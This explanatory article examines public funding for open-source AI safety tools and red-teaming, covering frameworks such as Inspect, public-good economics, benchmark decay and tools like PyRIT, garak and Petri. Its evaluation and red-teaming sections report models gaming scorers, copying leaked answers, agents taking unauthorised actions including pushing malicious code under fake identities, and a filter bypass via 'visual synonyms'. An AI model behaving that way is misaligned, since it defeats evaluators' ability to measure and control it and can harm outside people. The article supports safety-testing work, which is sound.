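# Public funding for open-source AI safety tools and red-teaming infrastructure

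## What AI safety tools do and who pays for them

AI safety tools are the software, test questions and facilities that people use to check AI systems for dangerous abilities, security flaws and harmful behaviour. Governments, charities and universities pay for them, and so do AI developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the tools are free for anyone to use. Supporters of public funding argue that free safety tools are a public good and that markets will supply too few of them. Critics reply that public money may only replace what companies would have spent anyway, that open tools can help attackers, and that governments may distort testing for political reasons. They also argue that developers should pay to test their own products.

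Two government bodies do much of the testing discussed below. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### One test from start to finish

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations of hacking ability use capture the flag, a game from human competitions in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a secret string of characters. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, includes a small version of the game with all the parts of a larger test.

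Someone first has to write each task, supplying a prompt, the files that the model will find on the practice computer, and the correct flag. A task becomes less useful once its solution is public. Cybench, a standard set of 40 such challenges, reuses problems from past competitions, and former competitors had posted solutions to many of them online. When the American centre, then still CAISI, searched its old test records, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had on a few occasions downloaded a walkthrough and copied the flag from it. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Testers therefore keep some questions secret, as a held-out test set. For CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit a known software vulnerability, the centre uses an internal version that mixes public and private tasks.

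An evaluation framework is software for writing, running, scoring and logging evaluations. In the flag exercise, the framework sends the prompt to the model, the model replies with a command, and the framework runs the command and returns the output. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The tutorial sets the limit at 30 messages and allows three tries at the flag. The tester can run the same test on a rival developer's model by changing a few words in the command that starts the test.

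Commands from a model are untrusted code, so the framework runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which an AI system can act without reaching outside systems. Here the sandbox is a Docker container, which is walled off from the rest of the computer it runs on. Testers sometimes loosen this isolation on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that staff ran 122 times across seven models, with internet access left open because a human attacker would have it too. In 10 of the runs, agents (models acting through tools over many steps) took a total of 19 unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake online identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused it. No agent broke out of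 the sandbox; they used the internet access they already had. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, and is now building it, along with finer controls on network access.

After the model submits an answer, a scorer grades it. If the answer is a flag, the scorer only has to look for the right string. Another exercise in the tutorial asks for advice on how to store passwords, which has no single correct wording, so a language model grades it. By default, the grader is the same model that is being tested, but the tester can choose a different one.

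Automatic scorers check a proxy for what the tester cares about, and the proxy can be a poor one. Some CVE-Bench tasks, for example, count as solved when the target server stops responding, and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved this by flooding a server with random data instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports that such shortcuts produced the successful result in at least 4.8% of the centre's records for CVE-Bench, compared with 0.3% for looked-up answers on Cybench. Keeping tasks secret does little to prevent this kind of cheating, because the model needs only a flaw in the grading. The 4.8% figure comes from a version of CVE-Bench that was already partly private.

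The framework logs every message, command and result, and a person has to read at least some of the logs. A score alone doesn't show whether a model failed a task, refused it, or had broken tools. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports finding both refusals and tool faults in a review of 6,390 transcripts. Many of AISI's transcripts are the equivalent of dozens of pages long. Reading everything by hand can take prohibitively long, as CAISI warned other evaluators, while spot checks can miss rare behaviour. AISI and CAISI now use language models to flag suspicious passages, which people then check.

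Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for reviewing transcripts. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. The institute's staff still review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes.

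### Red teaming

An evaluation can only catch failures that somebody anticipated when writing its tasks. In red teaming, people look for the rest by trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm. The practice comes from the military and cybersecurity. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as an organised search for an AI system's weak points, often done under controlled conditions and with the developer's help.

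Red teaming can produce findings quite unlike a test score. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, a model that converses aloud, would sometimes imitate the voice of the person speaking to it without being asked. Red teamers also got around the image generator DALL-E's ban on sexual content by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the filter before release.

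Red teamers may write attacks by hand, have an AI model generate them in bulk, or use software to produce variations on a few human-written examples. Their best finds often become evaluations, so a framework can test every later version of the model for a weakness that may have taken an expert a week to discover. Funding for red teaming may therefore also produce reusable tests, provided that somebody writes up the findings in a usable form.

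The results depend heavily on which version of the model the red team gets. Testing a version without safety measures can show early what the model is capable of, but Ahmad and colleagues caution that this version is harder to use and does not behave like the eventual product. Testing the finished product shows the behaviour users will see, but only once they already have it. Red-teaming infrastructure means the software, isolated computers, model access, data and organised testers that this work needs.

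*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events to ask who gets to define problematic behaviour and whose interests the exercise protects. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. This is sensible, since the staff know the model best, but it also means that whoever organises a red-teaming exercise has a good deal of influence over what it can find, which is one reason to care who pays for it.

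### Five things that funding can buy

Money for AI safety testing goes to code, test content, computing and model access, people's time, and organised exercises. Paying for one of these does not provide the others.

Code covers frameworks, sandboxes, log viewers and the programs that scan transcripts. Its licence, the legal terms on which the owner releases it, determines whether other people can reuse it. An open-source tool's licence lets anyone use, study, change and share its code. Inspect has the MIT licence, according to the package listing *Framework for large language model evaluations*, and may even be resold commercially if the copyright notice stays attached. Some writers use "open" more loosely. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) includes models whose trained parameters are public but whose other components may not be. The paper also reports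 that safety tools have multiplied so quickly that many duplicate one another or do not work together, and developers lose time making them fit. More money for code could make this problem worse.

Test content means the tasks, reference answers and scoring rules. It needs more care than it appears to. In some runs of AISI's hacking test, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to exceed such limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sound. It is adding checks that the intended solution works. Publication can also ruin test content, though it does not make a framework's code less useful. If the answer to a hacking challenge is on the internet, the challenge may measure little more than the ability to search.

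Users of a free tool still have to find their own computing and model access. Anyone can install Inspect, but running it requires a model, which usually means either an account with a developer that charges for use or enough hardware to host a model oneself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published guidance on the rest of its set-up with *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, including where to run untrusted code, how to audit and control the cost of calls to developers' models, and how to host the largest downloadable models on a supercomputer. AISI observed that teams attempting serious evaluation tend to build all this from scratch.

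Testing an unreleased model, or a released one with its filters off, requires the developer's consent, and this access has no list price. AISI can switch off certain filters because developers treat it as a trusted partner. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the American centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. Without such an agreement, even a well-funded university group can test only what the public can use.

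Nearly every step above takes people's time, whether to write tasks, attack models, read logs or keep the software working. Some of that time is expensive because few people can do the job. OpenAI brought in scientists to judge how well its o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols, which a general software tester could not have done. Security also takes staff time. AISI contained its July 2026 incident within about an hour of discovery because a team was available to investigate an odd data transfer.

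Organised exercises bring many testers together in public events, competitions with prizes, or shared facilities. They use the other four items and add costs for recruitment, rules, prizes and sorting the results. They appeal to governments because a crowd may try things that a small expert team would not. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has described competitions in which participants devise new attacks on models and their defences as a distinctive way to assess how secure AI systems are. NIST has also announced a test bed, a similar kind of project in which researchers can bring systems to a closed facility for testing.

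### Who pays

AI developers pay to test their own models, and OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Charities and universities work on a smaller scale, often together. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University funded the project that François and colleagues report on, in which more than 45 participants mapped the available open safety tools and the gaps between them. Its working group included staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, so even this charitable project relied on people whose salaries developers pay.

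The British and American institutes have the most developed government programmes, with rather different assignments. AISI evaluates advanced models to find risks before they reach the public, and it builds and gives away much of the software it uses. CAISSI is the AI industry's main point of contact within the US government. By its own description, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for possible hidden backdoors, and promotes American dominance of international standards. That last task has no obvious connection with safety, and it affects what the centre can be expected to fund.

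Public money came into the field in roughly this order:

- **2019:** The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency began a programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, that paid for research on attacks that fool machine-learning systems and on defences against them.
- **October 2023:** President Biden's executive order on AI gave NIST the job of developing guidelines for red teaming.
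- **November 2023:** Britain founded AISI, under the name AI Safety Institute, and the US government announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST.
- **March 2024:** The American institute had an initial budget of $10 million, according to the online reference article *US AI Safety Institute*.
- **May 2024:** AISI released Inspect as open-source software.
- **February 2025:** The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name.
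- **June 2025:** The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.
- **July 2026:** The two institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as the UK AI Security Institute announced.
- **September 2026:** President Trump signed an order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.
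- **October 2026:** The centre's present name, CAISSI, was in use by the 12th, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- **November 2026:** CAISSI's allocation stood at $10 million a year, the same figure as in 2024 and about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

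## When a safety tool is a public good and why it may be underfunded

The economic argument for public funding starts from two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable if its owner can keep out people who have not paid. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good:

| | The owner can keep non-payers out | Nobody can practically keep non-payers out |
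|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private good: an hour on a rented computer | Common good: fish in the open ocean |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Club good: an academic journal | Public good: a stable climate |

The fish, the journal and the climate are examples from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 16 researchers at Oxford, Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because people can benefit from it without paying, which economists call free riding.

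### Where safety tools fit

Open-source code comes closest to a pure public good. A thousand people can run copies of the same evaluation framework without interfering with one another, and once the code is released under a permissive licence, nobody can realistically withdraw it. Maintainers' time is more like a common-pool resource, such as fish in the ocean. Anyone can usually file a bug report, but an hour spent on one user's bug is unavailable for everyone else's, so a popular tool can run short of maintainers' time.

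Computing power and a specialist's time are ordinary private goods. For example, a biologist who spends a day attacking one model cannot spend that day attacking another. Access to an unreleased model is harder to classify, because a developer can grant it to many testers as easily as to one but can also refuse them all.

Test questions can be as easy to copy as code, but a held-out test set is useful only while its owner restricts access to it, so it is excludable by design. It is also somewhat rival. Scoring one more model does not use up the questions, but each additional person who sees them makes a leak more likely, and a leak can spoil the set for everybody. An organised red-teaming exercise has a limited number of places, but its findings can be a public good if the organisers publish them, since they can help people who did not attend.

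A safety tool is a public good only if its owner lets anyone use it for free. A lighthouse's owner cannot limit the light to ships that have paid, but a program's owner can sell it or keep it on an internal server. Inspect is a public good because AISI released it under an open licence. If AISI had kept the code to itself, taxpayers would have paid just as much and nobody outside could have used it. A funder who wants a public good therefore has to ensure that both the current version and later ones are released openly, since the owner can close the next version.

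A closed tool can still produce a public benefit. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the safety that everyone enjoys from the tools that help provide it, some of which may be excludable. If a secret test leads a developer to fix a dangerous model before launch, people who have never heard of the test are safer. This is a reasonable argument for governments to pay for tests they don't publish, but the benefit depends on the developer acting on the results.

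### What a framework is worth to its users

A person buying a private good only has to compare its price with its value to them. Everybody uses the same unit of a public good, so the relevant value is the total across all users. In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson worked out that spending on a public good should continue until its marginal cost (the cost of a little more of it) equals the sum of its marginal benefits to all users. For n users, the condition is MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

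A hypothetical framework costs £2.0 million a year, and 40 organisations would each gain £150,000 a year from using it. The total value is £6.0 million a year, three times the cost. But an organisation that built the framework alone would lose £1.85 million a year, so none of them builds it.

If all 40 organisations shared the bill, each would pay £50,000 and come out £100,000 ahead. But an organisation that expects the others to go ahead anyway does better by refusing, because it then keeps the full £150,000. The project could survive some refusals. Fourteen contributors could still cover the cost at about £143,000 each, and each would know that leaving would end the project. A voluntary deal is therefore possible, but every organisation would rather be one of the 26 that pay nothing, so they may all wait a long time for others to commit.

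A company could also supply the framework without public help by charging for it. A closed version priced at £60,000 a year would bring in £2.4 million if all 40 organisations bought it. But suppose there are also 100 university groups that would each gain £20,000 from it. None of them would pay £60,000, so £2.0 million of possible benefit would be lost, even though giving them access would cost almost nothing. Free access is therefore part of the case for publicly funding code, and that case is stronger when many potential users are small or poor.

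Samuelson's rule also covers how much to spend. Suppose one more engineer would cost £120,000 a year and make the framework worth £4,000 a year more to each of the 40 organisations. The total benefit would be £160,000, so the engineer is worth hiring, even though no single organisation would pay the salary. If the next engineer would add only £2,500 per organisation, or £100,000 in total, hiring them would overfund the framework, even though it is a public good.

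Taxes cost society more than they raise, because they discourage some work and investment and governments have to spend money collecting them. If this extra cost is 30%, a figure assumed purely for illustration, the £2.0 million framework costs society £2.6 million. Its benefits still exceed its cost by £3.4 million, but it now needs at least 18 users at £150,000 each to be worth funding, up from 14. The value of the first extra engineer only just covers the new cost of £156,000.

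The £150,000 figure is the least certain one here because users of a free tool never have to show what it is worth to them. They have an incentive to exaggerate its value when a government asks whether to keep funding it, and to understate it when asked to contribute. Download counts do not solve this problem, since a download may be worth a great deal or nothing.

If one of the 40 organisations instead valued the framework at £2.5 million, it would build the framework by itself, because it would gain £500,000 after paying the full cost. If it also released the code, the other 39 would get £5.85 million of benefit for free. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, calls a group with a member like this a privileged group. A £2.0 million government grant would then replace money the organisation was going to spend anyway, and society would lose £600,000 in tax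 costs with no benefit in return. Economists call this displacement crowding out, and whether it happens depends on who the users are.

The £2.5 million user could easily be a large AI developer, but there is still a case for public funding. The developer has no obvious reason to release what it builds, especially if some of the other 39 users are competitors. It will also hire the extra engineer only if the work is worth £120,000 to the developer, so it may never write features that mainly help outsiders. In a privileged group, public money is better spent on getting the tool released and adding those missing features than on building its core.

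Governments can also be the large user. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may provide some AI safety for their own reasons, for instance by setting standards that suit them, and that other countries would also benefit. They add that states acting separately may also worsen competition between them.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions to many public goods do not count equally, as they did in the framework example. Suppose three developers put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety. If total effort matters, society gets 16 units of protection, and one more unit from any of them adds to it. If only the best effort matters, society gets 9, and a little more work by the developer who put in 5 changes nothing. If the weakest effort matters, society gets 2, and funding either of the other two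 developers adds no protection. Hirshleifer's example of the weakest-effort case was a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own land, so the lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected.

The value of an evaluation framework's core depends mostly on the best version anyone produces. Once one good framework is available to everybody, a second that does the same job adds little. François and colleagues found duplication among open safety tools, which is what one would expect when many funders each pay for their own. This is a reason to prefer a few large, long-term grants to many small ones. I would still fund more than one framework, because funders seldom know in advance which project will turn out best, and a fault in a framework that everyone used would distort everyone's results.

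Unlike contributions to the framework itself, contributions to the tests that run on it add up, because a test of biological knowledge cannot replace a test of hacking. Small teams with unusual expertise can therefore be well worth funding.

Finding flaws combines two of these patterns. For any one flaw, the best effort is enough, because if one team finds it and tells the developer, the other teams didn't need to look. But nobody knows beforehand which team will find it. If each red team independently has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, five teams have a 67% chance between them, and ten have an 89% chance. Ten more would add only about 10 percentage points. If the teams all use the same software and try the same tricks, their chances are not independent and the tenth team may add almost nothing, so a funder gets more from varied approaches than from additional teams. Across many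 flaws, total effort matters again, because teams can search in different places.

The safety of deployed systems often depends on the weakest safeguards among models capable enough to do harm. A criminal seeking help from AI can use whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards, however well other models have been tested. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, which needs surveillance everywhere because an outbreak in one country can reach the rest. The comparison is a little too strong, since a poorly guarded model that can do very little is not much of a threat.

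Interdependence can also weaken the incentive to take precautions. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) quotes earlier work on infrastructure which found that organisations may choose not to protect themselves because others' failures can hurt them anyway. That work recommended that businesses form coalitions to analyse their shared risks. Where safety depends on the weakest effort, public funders can do more by making tests cheap and easy to run, and by helping developers with small safety teams run them, than by giving another million to the best-equipped institute. Funding cannot make an unwilling developer run even a free test, so rules are needed as well.

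Jackson also gives a reason to think underfunding may be less severe than the theory suggests. AI accidents reduce the benefits of AI, so a company or country that handles them well may end up ahead of rivals that adopted the technology sooner. This gives a business good reason to protect its own operations, but much less reason to write tests for other businesses to use.

### Global public goods and the problem of capabilities

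Blomquist and colleagues extend the free-riding argument to governments, since much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people in other countries. They divide the public goods into three layers. The technical layer includes open evaluation tools and testing frameworks, which can be shared freely but, unlike clean air, have to be built and maintained. The knowledge layer is scientific understanding of AI and its risks. The institutional layer includes incident-response procedures and other practices that organisations can copy from one another.

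Expertise is scarce in all of these layers. Software, papers and procedures are easy to copy, but the expertise needed to use them is concentrated in a small number of institutions and regions. Releasing a tool for free may therefore most benefit organisations that already have skilled staff and computers. Spreading the benefits further also requires paying for training and support, which are private goods.

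Several of the paper's objections concern the phrase "global public good" itself. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the developers with the most power to improve it may feel less responsible. Companies that expect to have to share every safety advance may invest less in safety. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will delay their access to AI, much as some feared that limits on carbon emissions would hold back their industries. The paper recommends a programme of research but no particular policy. It supports the claim that safety may be underfunded but does not measure the shortfall.

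Their most important warning for funders is that work on AI safety is often hard to separate from work on making AI more powerful, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work is fairly easy to keep separate, including tests of safety properties, tools that detect harmful content, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Other work is closely tied to capabilities, such as making models more reliable or building evaluations that themselves need sophisticated AI reasoning.

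The flag-finding exercise, for example, is scored automatically, so a developer can also use it for training by letting a model attempt it thousands of times and reinforcing whatever works. A government that pays for a large public collection of such tasks may therefore improve both the measurement of hacking ability and the ability itself. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive advances through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only some of the details. They also warn of "safety-washing", which means describing advances in capability as safety work. A funder who pays for anything with "safety" in its title is easily misled in this way.

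Entanglement also affects who will fund a tool, though the paper does not develop this point. If a tool helps developers build better products, they already have a reason to pay for it. The tools most likely to be underfunded are those with little commercial use, such as an incident-reporting system or a test whose only likely result is bad news about a product. Public money probably adds more there, and it carries less risk of speeding up capabilities.

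### Tests that wear out

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions people use to compare AI systems, lose their value as models improve, whereas code can last for years with maintenance. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) build an economic model of this loss of value and conclude that governments should fund benchmarks.

In one model of benchmarking, a system's score is its true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise divided by B, the benchmark's validity. Bias can come from leaked questions or from a developer tuning its system to the test. The variance of the noise term, which measures how widely scores scatter, is proportional to 1/B². If validity falls by half, the variance quadruples, and a gap between two systems' scores that was once large enough to indicate a real difference may now be due to chance.

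A benchmark's validity comes from its individual questions. Esposito and Zhang write the usefulness of a question as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or become predictable. φ is highest when difficulty and ability match, because a question can't be used to distinguish between leading models if they all answer it correctly or all get it wrong. As c rises, the useful questions are increasingly hard ones, which few people can write. AI systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within 18 months of its introduction.

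A benchmark therefore needs ongoing funding. If it loses 40% of its validity in a year (an invented figure), someone has to write new questions to restore it. A one-off grant pays for a test that will slowly stop working, and each replacement question is likely to cost more as AI improves.

The case for public money is that a benchmark's producer can capture only part of its social value, because regulators, researchers and customers all use the scores. Suppose that a new batch of questions costs £150,000 to write and is worth £400,000 in total to everyone who relies on the results. A producer who could capture a quarter of that value would earn £100,000, which is less than the cost, and so would not write the questions. Companies may also pay for benchmarks that make their own products look good, so the market can supply too few independent tests and too many flattering ones.

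I find the logic convincing, but the evidence is thin. Esposito and Zhang use records from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, covering more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. The premium people earned over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This is decent evidence that the expertise is scarce, though it comes from a business with an interest in demand for such experts. It does not show that society buys too little of that expertise. Esposito and Zhang list the real value of α as an open question, and without it the size of the shortfall is unknown. Costs might also rise more slowly than they expect if AI systems can write and check some of the hard questions.

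Esposito and Zhang describe a benchmark as non-excludable once it serves as a public standard, but they also want its live questions kept secret. The questions would then be excludable, and the public good would be the trustworthy scores. People could trust those scores only if they knew enough about how the institution worked, so Esposito and Zhang want it to be independent of the companies it tests and to publish its methods, its experts' credentials and its rules for retiring questions. They take NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory as models.

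### Whether the benefits would cover the cost

Public-good theory can explain why markets might spend too little on safety tools, but a government still needs some idea of what its money would achieve. Without a forecast, it can use break-even analysis, which starts from the cost and works out how large the benefit would have to be. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a 2026 cost-benefit report uses this method to test whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

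The simplest calculation divides a programme's yearly cost by the loss it might prevent. The result is how much the programme must reduce the yearly chance of that loss to pay for itself. Jackson cites estimates that a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 caused more than $5 billion in damage to American companies and about $13 billion worldwide. The update had nothing to do with AI, but the damage gives a sense of scale. A programme costing $100 million a year to prevent an AI accident of that size would break even if it cut the yearly chance by 2 percentage points, counting only American losses, or by about 0.8 points, counting losses worldwide. The threshold for one country is higher because much of the benefit goes abroad, which is an example of the global free-riding problem. The American testing centre, which receives $10 million a year, would need to cut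 the chance by 0.2 points to break even on American losses alone. Adding the assumed 30% cost of taxation raises all of these thresholds by 30%.

The method's weakness is that its result depends heavily on the assumed size of the loss. If the loss is $500 billion rather than $5 billion, the $100 million programme needs to cut the yearly chance by only 0.02 percentage points. People can therefore justify almost any programme or reject most of them, depending on whether they think a catastrophe of that size is plausible. Better estimates of severe losses would narrow the disagreement. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government get them by requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

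*Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* uses an economic model and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no value. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year, about 30,000 times the American centre's allocation. But the model's conclusions depend on how well the spending works, so they do not show that 30,000 times as much testing software would be worth buying.

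How well the spending works is the hardest part to estimate. The advocacy group ARI argues that federal research money has repeatedly sped up science, and cites the National Institutes of Health, whose funding increased biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) finds that estimates of the return on the nearly $150 billion a year that America spends on public research vary widely with the method and data. Patents are also a poor guide to the value of a safety test. A more direct measure would be which flaws a funded tool uncovered, what developers changed as a result, and how many of those flaws they would have found anyway.

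## What companies and charities already supply

The simplest objection to public funding is that free safety tools already exist and taxpayers did not pay for them. Technology companies write red-teaming software for their own use and release it, and charities pay for some of the tests that companies neglect. Investors are also backing firms that sell AI security. One of these, HiddenLayer, raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). The same sum would fund the American testing centre at its present allocation for ten years. With this much private money available, a government grant may mostly pay for work that would have been done anyway.

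### Tools that companies maintain

Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the Python Risk Identification Tool, automates attacks on AI models and the applications that use them. A tester can run a fixed set of attacks as a repeatable scan, or let the software hold a conversation and adapt to the target's replies. It works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as those Microsoft hosts. Microsoft's AI red team writes it with outside contributors. Version 1.0 came out in July 2026, and version 1.2.1 was available by early December. An outside assessment by Rubinlake, also titled *PyRIT*, counts about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to the end of September, though automated systems that reinstall software every day can inflate such figures.

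The chip company NVIDIA backs garak, which scans a language model for known weaknesses much as older security software scans a computer network. One group of its tests, for example, encodes forbidden requests to see whether the model will decode and answer them. In its publication *garak*, NVIDIA promises to keep supporting the project and reports that many other companies have built products on it. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security software, counts 71 contributors and lists a release in February 2026. Garak and PyRIT also borrow from each other. PyRIT's developers, for example, adapted attack techniques from garak for version 1.0.

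Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 to test how models behave. One AI model, the auditor, acts out a scenario with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript for problems such as deception or flattery. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to measure whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic added 70 scenarios in *Petri 2.0* (2026), then handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, in May 2026 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic wanted people to see the results as neutral, which suggests it thinks a safety test loses some credibility when a developer owns it.

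Volunteers at EleutherAI started one of the older tools, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of amateur and professional researchers, later became a non-profit, and still maintains the harness. The tool runs many standard academic benchmarks the same way on every model so people can compare the scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, used it for a public leaderboard. Company money supported this tool too, since EleutherAI depends on donations and its early donors included Hugging Face and the AI developer Stability AI.

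Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes test results for free. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gray Swan also collects new attacks through public competitions and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. It offered another $300,000 when it relaunched the competitions in October (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

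Gray Swan, a private company, publishes plenty of bad news about most of the leading AI developers' products in its tracker. This counts against the theory that nobody will pay for such news. Anyone may reuse the tracker's charts and their data, but Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so outsiders cannot run the tests to check the scores or test a new model.

### Why companies give tools away

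Companies release these tools mainly because they need them anyway. Microsoft's red team was already using PyRIT when Microsoft (2024) announced its release. Once a team has written such a program, publishing the code costs little, and outsiders may contribute corrections and new attacks.

Free tools can also help companies sell other products. Microsoft built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its commercial platform for developing AI applications (Microsoft, 2025). NVIDIA's *garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* is a version of the tool packaged for NeMo Evaluator, the company's evaluation software. NVIDIA also has a broader interest, since businesses that feel safe using AI will buy more chips.

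A company whose tool becomes the usual one gains influence over standards, because its choices about what to measure become everyone's defaults. PyRIT may be becoming such a tool. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* picked it as the first tool to review partly because Microsoft and other model developers already used it heavily. Open projects also help with recruitment, since an employer can see how well outsiders work before hiring them. Petri came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers. Reputation is another motive, and François and colleagues consider it a key one for safety work wherever regulation is still unsettled.

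Most of these motives should last as long as companies sell AI, so the sceptics have a good case when it comes to general-purpose attack software. A government that paid for a new rival to PyRIT and garak would probably waste much of the money.

### Charities and shared funds

Companies can also pool their money. The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) began in February 2025 with backing from Google, OpenAI, the chat service Discord, the games company Roblox and several charities. It raised more than $27 million for its first four years, or nearly $7 million a year, about two-thirds of the American testing centre's allocation. Its tools mostly help online services find and review harmful material, including posts and messages to chatbots. They do little to test AI models for dangerous abilities, but ROOST still shows how companies can overcome free riding.

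ROOST's members had already run into problems from the lack of shared tools. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025), Discord and other companies once paid a start-up, Smyte, to scan their services for abuse. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord then had to build from scratch what Snap and Reddit had each already built privately. Safety engineers told ROOST's founders that they kept writing the same tool at one employer after another.

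ROOST's first big project turned commercial moderation software into a public good. In July 2025 it used charitable donations and free legal work to buy the technology of Cove, the start-up that sold the software. Cove had run it as a service for customers, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it for organisations to run themselves. ROOST released version 1.0, now called Coop, in June 2026. More than 50 people have contributed to it, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). One user, which serves tens of millions of people, estimates in ROOST's *Coop 1.0* that switching cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. That estimate comes from a single user and appears in the supplier's own announcement, but even a much smaller saving across many companies would soon repay the cost of the purchase.

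Free riding persists. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not partners at the launch, though all three can use the code. A company outside the fund can still contribute something, as Meta did by writing an open tool that Coop connects to.

Charities working alone have paid for some of the tests that governments now use. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the Cybench hacking challenges and LAB-Bench, which testers use to assess biological risks before a model's release.

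Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts charitable spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times what charities gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, roughly six to nine times AISI's present budget. The figure also includes policy research, scholarships and training courses, so tools receive only part of it.

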